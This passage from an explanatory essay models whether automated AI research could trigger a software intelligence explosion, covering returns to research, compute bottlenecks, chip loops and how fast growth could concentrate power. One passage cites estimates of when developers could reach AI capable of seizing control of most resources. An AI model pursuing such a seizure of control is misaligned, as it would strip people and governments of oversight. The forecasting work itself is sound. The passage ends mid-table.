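*Complexity no Bar to AI* also argues that improvement that stops far above the human level would transform the world just as surely as improvement without limit. Growth then has to accelerate for only a limited number of doublings, which is a much weaker requirement. In the example with e = 0.8, software efficiency grows a thousandfold in its first ten doublings, which take less than six years. Diminishing returns after that would come too late to prevent most of the change.

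## Could AI progress explode while the stock of chips stays fixed?

A developer may wait years for a large data centre, but it can install better software on its existing chips immediately. This is partly why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. If software alone is enough for an explosion, the companies that start with the most chips could pull far ahead before anyone else has time to build more chips. Most proposals for regulating AI also rely on tracking chips, and they would work badly if, within months, software multiplied what each chip can do.

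Researchers call an explosion in AI progress on a fixed stock of chips a software intelligence explosion. Developers would keep buying chips during one, but researchers hold the stock fixed to find out whether software improvements alone could cause it. Any growth in hardware would make an explosion more likely.

### When AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At first, a developer's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Later improvements are harder to find. If the second doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only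 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. So progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The software equation from the two-stock model has the same threshold. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency A, because doubling the efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. Then

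dA/dt = c × A^m × A^(1 − b)

growth rate of A = c × A^(m − b)

Here c is a constant, and m and b stand for duplicated research and harder ideas, as before. The growth rate rises with A if r = m ÷ b is above 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples each time and 1.7 when it grows by half.

Eth and Davidson guess that the first doubling after full automation might take a month or two, compared with about six months today, because AI would add so many researchers. The table uses one month.

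| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 100 days | 300 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 5 days | 74 days |

A value of r below 1 rules out runaway growth but still allows a year of very fast progress. Even with r at 0.7, five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, take only ten months. For a while, progress on fixed chips would be faster than the roughly 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute that hardware and software have recently provided together.

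### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because it also describes how software responds to human effort. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates,

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson give a crude example of how to estimate r. Over several decades, the median class of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computing degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they put little trust in that figure.

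In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For reinforcement learning, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data are compatible with almost anything from progress that quickly fades to explosive growth. Tadepalli lists their results for the other two fields, along with estimates from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil and colleagues (2024).

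| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Two of the four rows concern computer vision, so together they provide little more evidence than one row would. Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

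Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values and nothing else slowed it. The averages over the three fields are m = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as it does today, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

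By that point the same chips would do the work of about 360 times as many. A rival that ordered a very large data centre on the first day would probably still be waiting for it.

An m of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Other models cap m at 1, since researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. With m at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the higher value. The calculation is also cautious in starting from today's pace, since adding millions of AI researchers would probably speed up even the first doubling.

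It matters more whether past values of r would still hold on fixed chips. These estimates come from a period when hardware grew rapidly, and some of the gains credited to researchers, such as the transformer's, may have depended on that growth. Eth and Davidson add that researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale as they reached it. If the scale stopped growing, they would have to look for harder improvements at scales they had already explored.

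Other omissions make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly measure reductions in the compute needed for training, and leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also count researchers without regard to quality. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, making AI smarter adds more to research than running extra copies would.

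Eth and Davidson think that these omissions could raise r by up to a factor of two for later improvements and another factor of two for new abilities, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed stock of chips. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes values above and below 1, so it would be unreasonable to treat r > 1 as either established or refuted.

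### Experiments need chips too

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If a laboratory suddenly gained a million researchers but no extra chips, there would be a very long queue to run experiments. The researchers might be able to manage with fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. The main disagreement about software explosions is over how far that would work.

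Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can easily replace each other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and more of one soon becomes nearly useless without more of the other. A common formula for research effort is

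effort = (g × compute^ρ + (1 − g) × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

The weight on compute is g, and both inputs start at 1. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and even unlimited labour can raise effort by a factor of at most g^(1 ÷ ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for ρ = −0.2, which matches the formula when the two inputs have equal weight. With the same weights and ρ = −1, the limit is 2.

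A thirtyfold speed-up would initially fit a year of software progress into 12 days, so progress could surge even with a compute bottleneck. But research effort would then stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow again.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for an explosion in each case:

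- If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, and the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − g) × r > 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if b is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

They find a negative b fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

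To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. The equation is

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job advertisements and salary websites. They used chip rental rates for the price of compute and Epoch AI's estimates of training runs for the quantity. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated a σ of 2.58. Halving the price of compute relative to wages was thus associated with about six times as much compute per employee, which suggests that researchers and compute are good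 substitutes.

The result reverses if experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

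The same behaviour can support both results. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. A company keeps its staff and buys six times as much research compute, but its training runs also become six times as large. Measured in operations, the company has bought far more of something that got cheaper, which would suggest that compute can easily replace people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment has tripled, and the company still runs as many as before with the same staff, which would suggest that people can't replace experiments.

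Better algorithms don't relieve the bottleneck in the version with near-frontier experiments. They let an experiment use less compute, but they also make the frontier system more advanced, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic. They point out that if algorithms improve until a laptop can train a system like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Whether this helps depends on whether researchers can still learn anything about the best systems from experiments of that size.

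Neither estimate of σ deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio did change at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

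History gives some reason to doubt that plain compute and labour are strong complements. If training compute grew about fourfold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, compute per employee nearly doubled each year. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of people should by now be severely limiting progress, and it doesn't seem to be. But this argument doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume how many of those the companies could run.

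The answer then depends on how much researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, and Eth and Davidson think this suggests that AI researchers could skip many large experiments. They also expect AI to find errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and turn to work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts.

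To sustain an explosion under Whitfill and Wu's second version, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. If researchers learn to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but after that the number is fixed again. Nobody has shown that AI can keep improving in this way, and the past innovations that helped mainly at large scales suggest that it would be difficult.

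### Training time and data

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a new system can't help with research until it has been trained. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, so developers would have to train much faster or keep improving the same model without starting again.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Suppose a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The developer can use part of the gain to cut the run to about 20 days, and the rest to give the new system ten times as much effective compute as the last. If every run is somewhat shorter than the one before, progress can keep accelerating, but each new system improves less than it could have.

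Data may run short in some fields and not in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Mathematics and programming depend less on such text, because a computer can quickly check a model's own attempts. The same is partly true of AI research, where an AI system can change a training method and measure the effect. Biology depends more on slow and expensive laboratory work. A software explosion might therefore produce systems that are far better than people at programming and mathematics long before they are better at everything.

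### When people still do part of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI can do all the research and that many weak researchers can replace one strong one. Tadepalli's model drops both assumptions. It separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute).

Both have to improve. If AI gets cheaper to run but can still do only half the tasks, people doing the other half hold everything up. If AI learns to do more tasks but never gets cheaper to run, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more of them. Two limits on research output express this:

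research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. Better efficiency raises the first limit, and better capability raises the second.

For an explosion, each limit has to rise faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli writes this as two versions of r, which both have to be above 1:

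efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of the human share of tasks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

He measures the rates in logarithmic points per year. Efficiency grows by 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort grows by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers at frontier companies. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

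Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the human share is harder to measure. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and that this length grows at the rate METR measured, doubling every 131 days after 2023. Following Whitfill and colleagues, he credits 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. If σ is 0.61, the capability returns are about 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

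But METR chose those tasks for a test, and real research projects may differ in length. If research contains many more long tasks, each doubling automates less of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for this parameter, the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the uncertain ranges. Growth exploded in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor.

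The largest source of doubt is how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combined four estimates, and they disagree widely:

| Basis | Efficiency growth per year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
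| Training compute for language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language model improvements that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models. If these were the only kind of improvements that continued while the stock of chips stayed fixed, a software explosion would be impossible. But the row concerns training, while the supply of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them. The first row measures that cost directly, though from a small set of models over less than two years.

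Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments, so the 49 percent doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it between AI researchers and experiments, so including experiments could only make an explosion harder. On the other hand, the model treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task as merely more efficient, which may understate the value of choosing better research directions. It also always leaves some tasks to people, so it doesn't describe fully automated research.

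### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

Developers already hand much of their work to AI. According to figures Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 1 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. To make this estimate, the company divided its work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one.

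The 26 percent figure is more informative than the 80 percent figure, because writing code is only part of research. Tadepalli's formula implies that even unlimited AI labour on 26 percent of the tasks could raise research output to at most 2.2 times what people would achieve alone. A much larger acceleration would therefore be surprising at this stage, and the lack of one isn't evidence against a later explosion.

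Anthropic's figures also allow a rough check on the capability returns. The human share fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, or about 0.7 logarithmic points a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of about 2.5 before he separates software from hardware. With the slower rate, the capability returns would be about 1 instead of 3.45. Capability may therefore be a tighter constraint than his results suggest, but five months of one company's own ratings aren't conclusive, and automation may have been slow only because it had just begun.

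AI's research record is similarly mixed. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. One group of AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts, and an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But GPT-6 does not solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can.

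*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI can speed up its own progress without more people or chips. Chan and colleagues, citing that study, conclude that AI's productivity gains haven't reached this threshold but are probably approaching it with newer systems. Some of them, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, work for the companies developing these systems. They see more of the internal evidence than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in how people interpret it.

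The limit on research output rises steeply as automation spreads. By Tadepalli's formula, it would reach ten times the human level once AI could do about 60 percent of the work. If the human share at Anthropic kept shrinking as it did between March and August, the company would reach that 60 percent around mid-2027. Whether its research then ran close to ten times as fast would depend on how many AI researchers its chips could run and how many experiments those researchers had to wait for.

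## What changes if AI also designs and builds the chips?

AI researchers that have to wait to run experiments would get more done with more chips, which AI could help supply. In their Forethought essay on types of intelligence explosion, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. In the chip design loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI, which does more chip research. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work of mining the materials and building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

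These feedback loops matter most if software progress can't become explosive by itself. As in the two-stock model, loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth can cause it together.

According to the essay, AI will probably take over software research first, because AI companies have all the data on how their own staff work. Chip research would come later, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI, and testing ideas takes physical experiments. Chip production would come last because it also needs capable robots, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

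### How strong are the loops?

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new system, about 3 months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip design | Refitting factories and printing new chips, many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

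The percentages are judgments, and the authors call them very rough. They leave out regulation and conflict, which could stop any of the loops.

The figure for chip design is the best supported by data. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, an r of 5. The Moore's law figures that Thorstad used to argue against an explosion also give an r of about 5, since research effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill still set the figure no higher than 65 percent, because those inputs included equipment and experiments as well as thinking, and because progress may get harder as chips approach physical limits. The 80 percent for production is based on an argument about robots rather than data.

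They estimate a 75 percent chance that software and chip design together accelerate, and a 90 percent chance that all three loops together do. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be 82.5 percent for the first two and 96.5 percent for all three. Their lower estimates make sense only if whatever weakens one loop would probably weaken the others too.

### How far could they go?

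The limits in the last column come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note. The limit for chip design comes mostly from physics. Today's chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule of energy. Under Landauer's limit, a physical law, a joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits, and an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's number. Only a 200-fold improvement seems possible with the current kind of chip, so going further would require a new technology.

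For production, the note starts from an estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. It assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase in the energy used by AI chips. AI's share has probably grown since the estimate, which leaves less room for further growth. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

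The software limit is mostly a guess. A person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn from childhood to expertise, and the note assumes that the first AI to match top experts will need 10²⁹. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

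Even if the true limits are far lower than these, they could still allow a great deal of change. A limit of a thousandfold growth in chip production, for example, would allow about seven more years of growth at the current rate of 2.6-fold a year.

### Robots that build robots

Suppose 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, along with the tools and buildings they need. The next year, 2,000 robots can build 2,000 more. The percentage growth rate stays the same, so returns are constant. Research gets harder because the easiest ideas are found first, but the thousandth identical robot is no harder to build than the tenth. If the robots also improve robot design even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the last, and returns are increasing.

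This breaks down if the robots need something that they can't make more of, such as ore, energy or land. If R is the number of robots and N is a fixed supply of ore, a simple equation is

new robots per year = k × R^(1 − q) × N^q

The exponent q measures how much production depends on ore. If q is 0.1, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before, and after a thousandfold increase the next doubling takes twice as long as the first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reply that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. In the two-stock model, a q of 0.1 corresponds to returns to hardware, e, of about 0.9. With the values of m and b in the earlier example, growth then explodes if a is above 0.1, so even a weak effect of better software on production would be enough.

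Permits are a harder limit because neither more robots nor better ones can overcome them. If a government allows only 5,000 new robots a year, growth becomes linear. A similar cap on new chip factories would have the same effect.

### What delays do to growth

Even with constant returns, an industry can't double faster than its new capacity comes into use. Suppose an industry each year starts building k times its present capacity, and each addition starts to work after a fixed delay. Its steady growth rate g then satisfies

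g = k × e^(−g × delay)

| Delay | Doubling time if k = 1 | Doubling time if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 3 years | 24 months | 10 months |

With a three-year delay, making the industry ten times as productive makes it grow less than three times as fast. Reaching the limit on Earth requires about 17 doublings, which would take 33 years at 24 months each and 14 years at 10 months each. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that once AI does research fast enough, the length of a development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on one another.

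Better chip designs face shorter delays than better chipmaking machines. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, whereas ASML has to build a better machine and the factory has to install it. Better chips would also spread quickly, because new chips provide most of the world's computing power. If that computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips added that year provide 62 percent of the total at the end. If all of those chips had been twice as powerful, the total would have grown 4.2-fold.

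The argument that hardware limits would slow an intelligence explosion is older than today's AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware will soon bring human-level AI, and Sandberg summarised its reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If AI is limited by hardware, someone will build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford to run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the explosion will at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If AI is limited by missing ideas, chips will keep improving while researchers look for those ideas. When the ideas come, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once (a hardware overhang), and the explosion can be sudden.

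Today's developers train their AI systems with about as much computing power as they can afford, but training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run at least two million expert-level AI researchers on the chips it already has. An intelligence explosion could therefore start more abruptly than Shulman and Sandberg expected, even if a lack of hardware had held AI back until then. Their argument still applies afterwards, when the developer can add AI researchers only by improving its software or getting more chips.

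Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, improvements in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so growth starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as factories multiply. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, and then further progress has to wait for more hardware. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster. They point out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, so no law of nature requires years of delay. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and the comparison doesn't show when anyone could build a chip factory that quickly.

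### A model with the whole economy in it

More chips also cost money, which has to come from the rest of the economy. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) combines all these loops in one growth model. In the model, the supply of AI labour equals software quality multiplied by computing power. AI does part of the work in software research, chip research, other research and the production of goods. Production pays for machines and chips, and chip research raises the computing power each dollar buys.

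To find out when growth explodes, one can follow an extra 1 percent of AI labour through the economy. Here f is the share of a sector's work that AI does, and r is the returns to research effort in that sector:

- Software ends up f_S × r_S percent better.
- Chips end up f_C × r_C percent better.
- Production rises by f_Y percent, once the extra income has also paid for more machines.
- Other technology improves by f_O × r_O percent, which raises production by that amount divided by 1 − β. The share of output that depends on machines and buildings is β, about 0.4.

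Better software, better chips and more money to spend on chips all add to the supply of AI labour. Growth explodes if together they add more than the original 1 percent:

f_S × r_S + f_C × r_C + f_Y + f_O × r_O ÷ (1 − β) > 1

In words, the feedback through technology and through income has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and his co-authors took r from studies of past research. It is 5 for chips, 0.32 for other technology, and 0.83 or about 1.3 for software, depending on the field, which they round to 1. The condition becomes

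f_S + 5 × f_C + f_Y + 0.5 × f_O > 1

| What AI does | Left side |
|---|---|
| All software research | 1 |
| All production of goods | 1 |
| A fifth of chip research | 1 |
| All research except on software and chips | 0.5 |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.3 |

In the second row, robots build robots. This gives exactly constant returns, so any automated research on top of it makes growth explode. In the last row, a little automation outside software is enough to pass the threshold. Davidson and colleagues simulated that case for the 2026 version of the model, using figures based on trends in AI progress, and growth became infinite within six years.

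Such an explosion can look unremarkable for most of that time. Suppose the supply of AI labour first doubles in seven months, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The supply would become infinite after 70 months. After one year, it is only about 5 percent larger than it would have been if every doubling had taken seven months. It doubles about 18 times in the first five years, and the remaining doublings come in the last ten months.

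The result depends heavily on the value of 5 used for chip research, which accounts for about three quarters of what the last row adds to software. If that value were 1 and software's returns were 0.83, the left side would be 0.95 and growth wouldn't explode.

An r of 5 may be too high. Chan and colleagues mention that better chips have long powered better chip design tools. The calibrated model implies that if those tools had done more than a fifth of chip research, chip progress would have exploded decades ago. Instead, chips kept improving at a roughly steady pace. Either the tools did no more than a fifth of the research, or an r of 5 exaggerates what thinking can achieve without more equipment and experiments. The second explanation would also weaken the case for the chip design loop.

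The model also assumes that money buys working chips without delay. If an explosion needed new factories, six years would barely be enough for the first of them to be built and pay off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes in its list of future work adding a hardware sector and estimating such a condition with economic feedback.

### Who has what the explosion needs?

If better software alone can drive AI progress, the scarce inputs are existing chips and the best algorithms. American companies own most of both, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think power could end up with one country or even one company.

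If progress also needs better chips, the developers depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These companies and their governments can slow progress even though they don't control the AI. The self-improvement loop may not exist within any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when organisations share their improvements, research as a whole can amplify itself even if no single organisation's research does.

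If having AI design and build chips requires many new factories, mines and power plants, the advantage shifts to countries that can build them quickly. The essay names China and Saudi Arabia, and says authoritarian states might generally do better at this than democracies. Power would be spread more widely than in a software explosion, but some of it would go to governments that share little power with their own citizens.

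Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, give an example of how an AI company's dependence on other firms could spread power. Suppose OpenAI had to sell its AI's labour to ASML to speed up chip production. Everyone would see how powerful the AI was, and new factories would take time to build. ASML and the Netherlands could demand a say in what happened next, and might use it to press for safety measures.

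But Greenblatt and Mallen think it more likely than not that this opportunity never comes. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they see about a 60 percent chance that developers will reach AI capable of seizing control of most resources without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. This could happen without runaway software progress. A single burst of faster progress might be enough, or a developer might buy up existing production. When they wrote, AI chips took only about 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so converting the rest could have multiplied output by more than six. That would have required TSMC's agreement, but no new factories or new machines from ASML.

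### Can a leader get around its suppliers?

A rich developer could try to buy its suppliers, or at least their output. Greenblatt and Mallen put TSMC's revenue at about $100 billion a year, while the four largest buyers of AI hardware planned to spend over $700 billion on capital goods in 2026. These buyers could outbid phone makers for advanced capacity, and an exclusive contract would give one of them much of the control that ownership would. But its rivals can bid too, and a supplier with several large customers has good reason to avoid depending on one. The governments involved would probably block an outright sale of TSMC or ASML.

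High prices alone would make suppliers rich without giving them any say over AI. They gain a say only if they attach conditions to their sales and are willing to stop deliveries. Even then, they can withhold only what they haven't yet delivered, so they have little hold over a developer whose present chips are enough.

Chip design is easier to copy than chip manufacturing, and Google and Amazon already design their own chips. If AI learned to do all of Nvidia's research, anyone with that AI could do the same research, and the skills of Nvidia's engineers would no longer be scarce. Chip designers therefore have the most bargaining power while AI developers still need their data and experience. Manufacturers should keep their bargaining power for longer, since copying TSMC would require factories and machines as well as knowledge.

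Given enough time, a large state could copy even that. One reply to Greenblatt and Mallen argues that it would be extremely difficult to keep China from building powerful AI in the long run, because China could develop its own supply chain and put factories underground. If a leader made such a copy, the suppliers would lose their veto. A country that is behind could use its copy to compete, which could spread power even as it weakened the original suppliers.

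Coercing suppliers is mainly an option for states, as the American export controls show. If Washington backed an American developer, it could put pressure on the Netherlands or Taiwan, and control over whom the supplier sells to might pass to the American government. Outright force would achieve less, because an invader that captured TSMC's factories intact would still need machines and parts from ASML and other companies, which could refuse to deliver them. A supplier is a reliable check on a leader in AI only if the supplier's own government can resist pressure, and if the leader still needs the supplier when that government understands what is at stake.

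## When would a capability explosion put power in one actor's hands?

A leader that no longer depends on its suppliers still has rivals, and it gains on them only if it grows faster than they do. The growth law for a single reinvested stock, dx/dt = k × x^p, shows when that happens. Suppose two actors follow it separately with k = 1, and one starts with 2 units while the other starts with 1. These numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real company or country. The solution given earlier then becomes

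p = 0.5: x(t) = (√x₀ + t ÷ 2)²

p = 1: x(t) = x₀ × e^t

p = 1.5: x(t) = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ √x₀ − t ÷ 2)²

With p = 0.5, the leader has (1.41 + 5)² = 41.1 units at time 10 and the follower has (1 + 5)² = 36. The ratio between them has fallen from 2 to 1.14, although the leader's margin has grown from 1 unit to 5. With p = 1, both stocks grow by the same factor and the ratio stays at 2. With p = 1.5, the leader has 1 ÷ (0.707 − 0.5)² = 23.3 units at time 1 and the follower has 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)² = 4. After that the ratio climbs very quickly:

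| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 23.3 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 1.2 | 87 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 1.4 | 19,800 | 11.1 | 1,800 |

The leader's stock reaches infinity at time 1.41 and the follower's at time 2. So when each actor grows only from its own stock, any p above 1 both makes growth explode and widens the leader's lead.

Real actors also learn from each other. Suppose these two share every improvement at once, so that their combined stock X determines how fast both of them grow:

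growth rate of each actor = k × X^(p − 1)

If the actors share their technology and p = 1.5, the explosion comes sooner, at time 1.15, because the combined stock starts at 3. Both actors always grow by the same percentage, so the leader's stock stays twice the other's. At time 1 the leader has 111 units, nearly five times the 23 it would have had without sharing, but it holds only 67 percent of the total, compared with 85 percent if neither had shared.

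### One explosion without the other

Wealth can also concentrate without any actor's growth accelerating. Suppose two actors start with equal capital and each earns 40 percent a year on it. One reinvests three quarters of its income and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other reinvests a quarter and grows by 10 percent. After ten years the first has about 5.3 times as much capital as the second (1.3¹⁰ ÷ 1.1¹⁰), and after twenty years about 28 times as much. The growth rate of their combined capital rises from 20 percent towards 30, but only because the faster-growing actor holds a growing share of it.

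| Case | Does capability explode? | Does one actor's share keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns (p = 1.5), each actor keeps its technology to itself | Yes | Yes, from 67 to 99.9 percent by time 1.4 |
| Increasing returns (p = 1.5), actors share technology at once | Yes | No, it stays at 67 percent |
| Constant returns, unequal reinvestment | No | Yes, from 50 to 84 percent in ten years |
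| Diminishing returns (p = 0.5), equal reinvestment | No | No, it falls from 67 to 53 percent by time 10 |

Preventing a capability explosion would therefore not be enough to stop one actor from becoming dominant. Concentration also depends on how much each actor reinvests and whether actors can use each other's technology.

### A lead measured in doublings

In the example with p = 1.5 and no sharing, the follower reaches 2 units at time 0.59. From then on it repeats everything the leader did, 0.59 later. The lead in time never changes. The ratio explodes because the leader fits more and more doublings into that interval:

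ratio = 2^(number of doublings during the lead)

A lead of six months can thus mean almost nothing or almost everything:

| Doubling time | How far ahead a six-month lead puts the leader |
|---|---|
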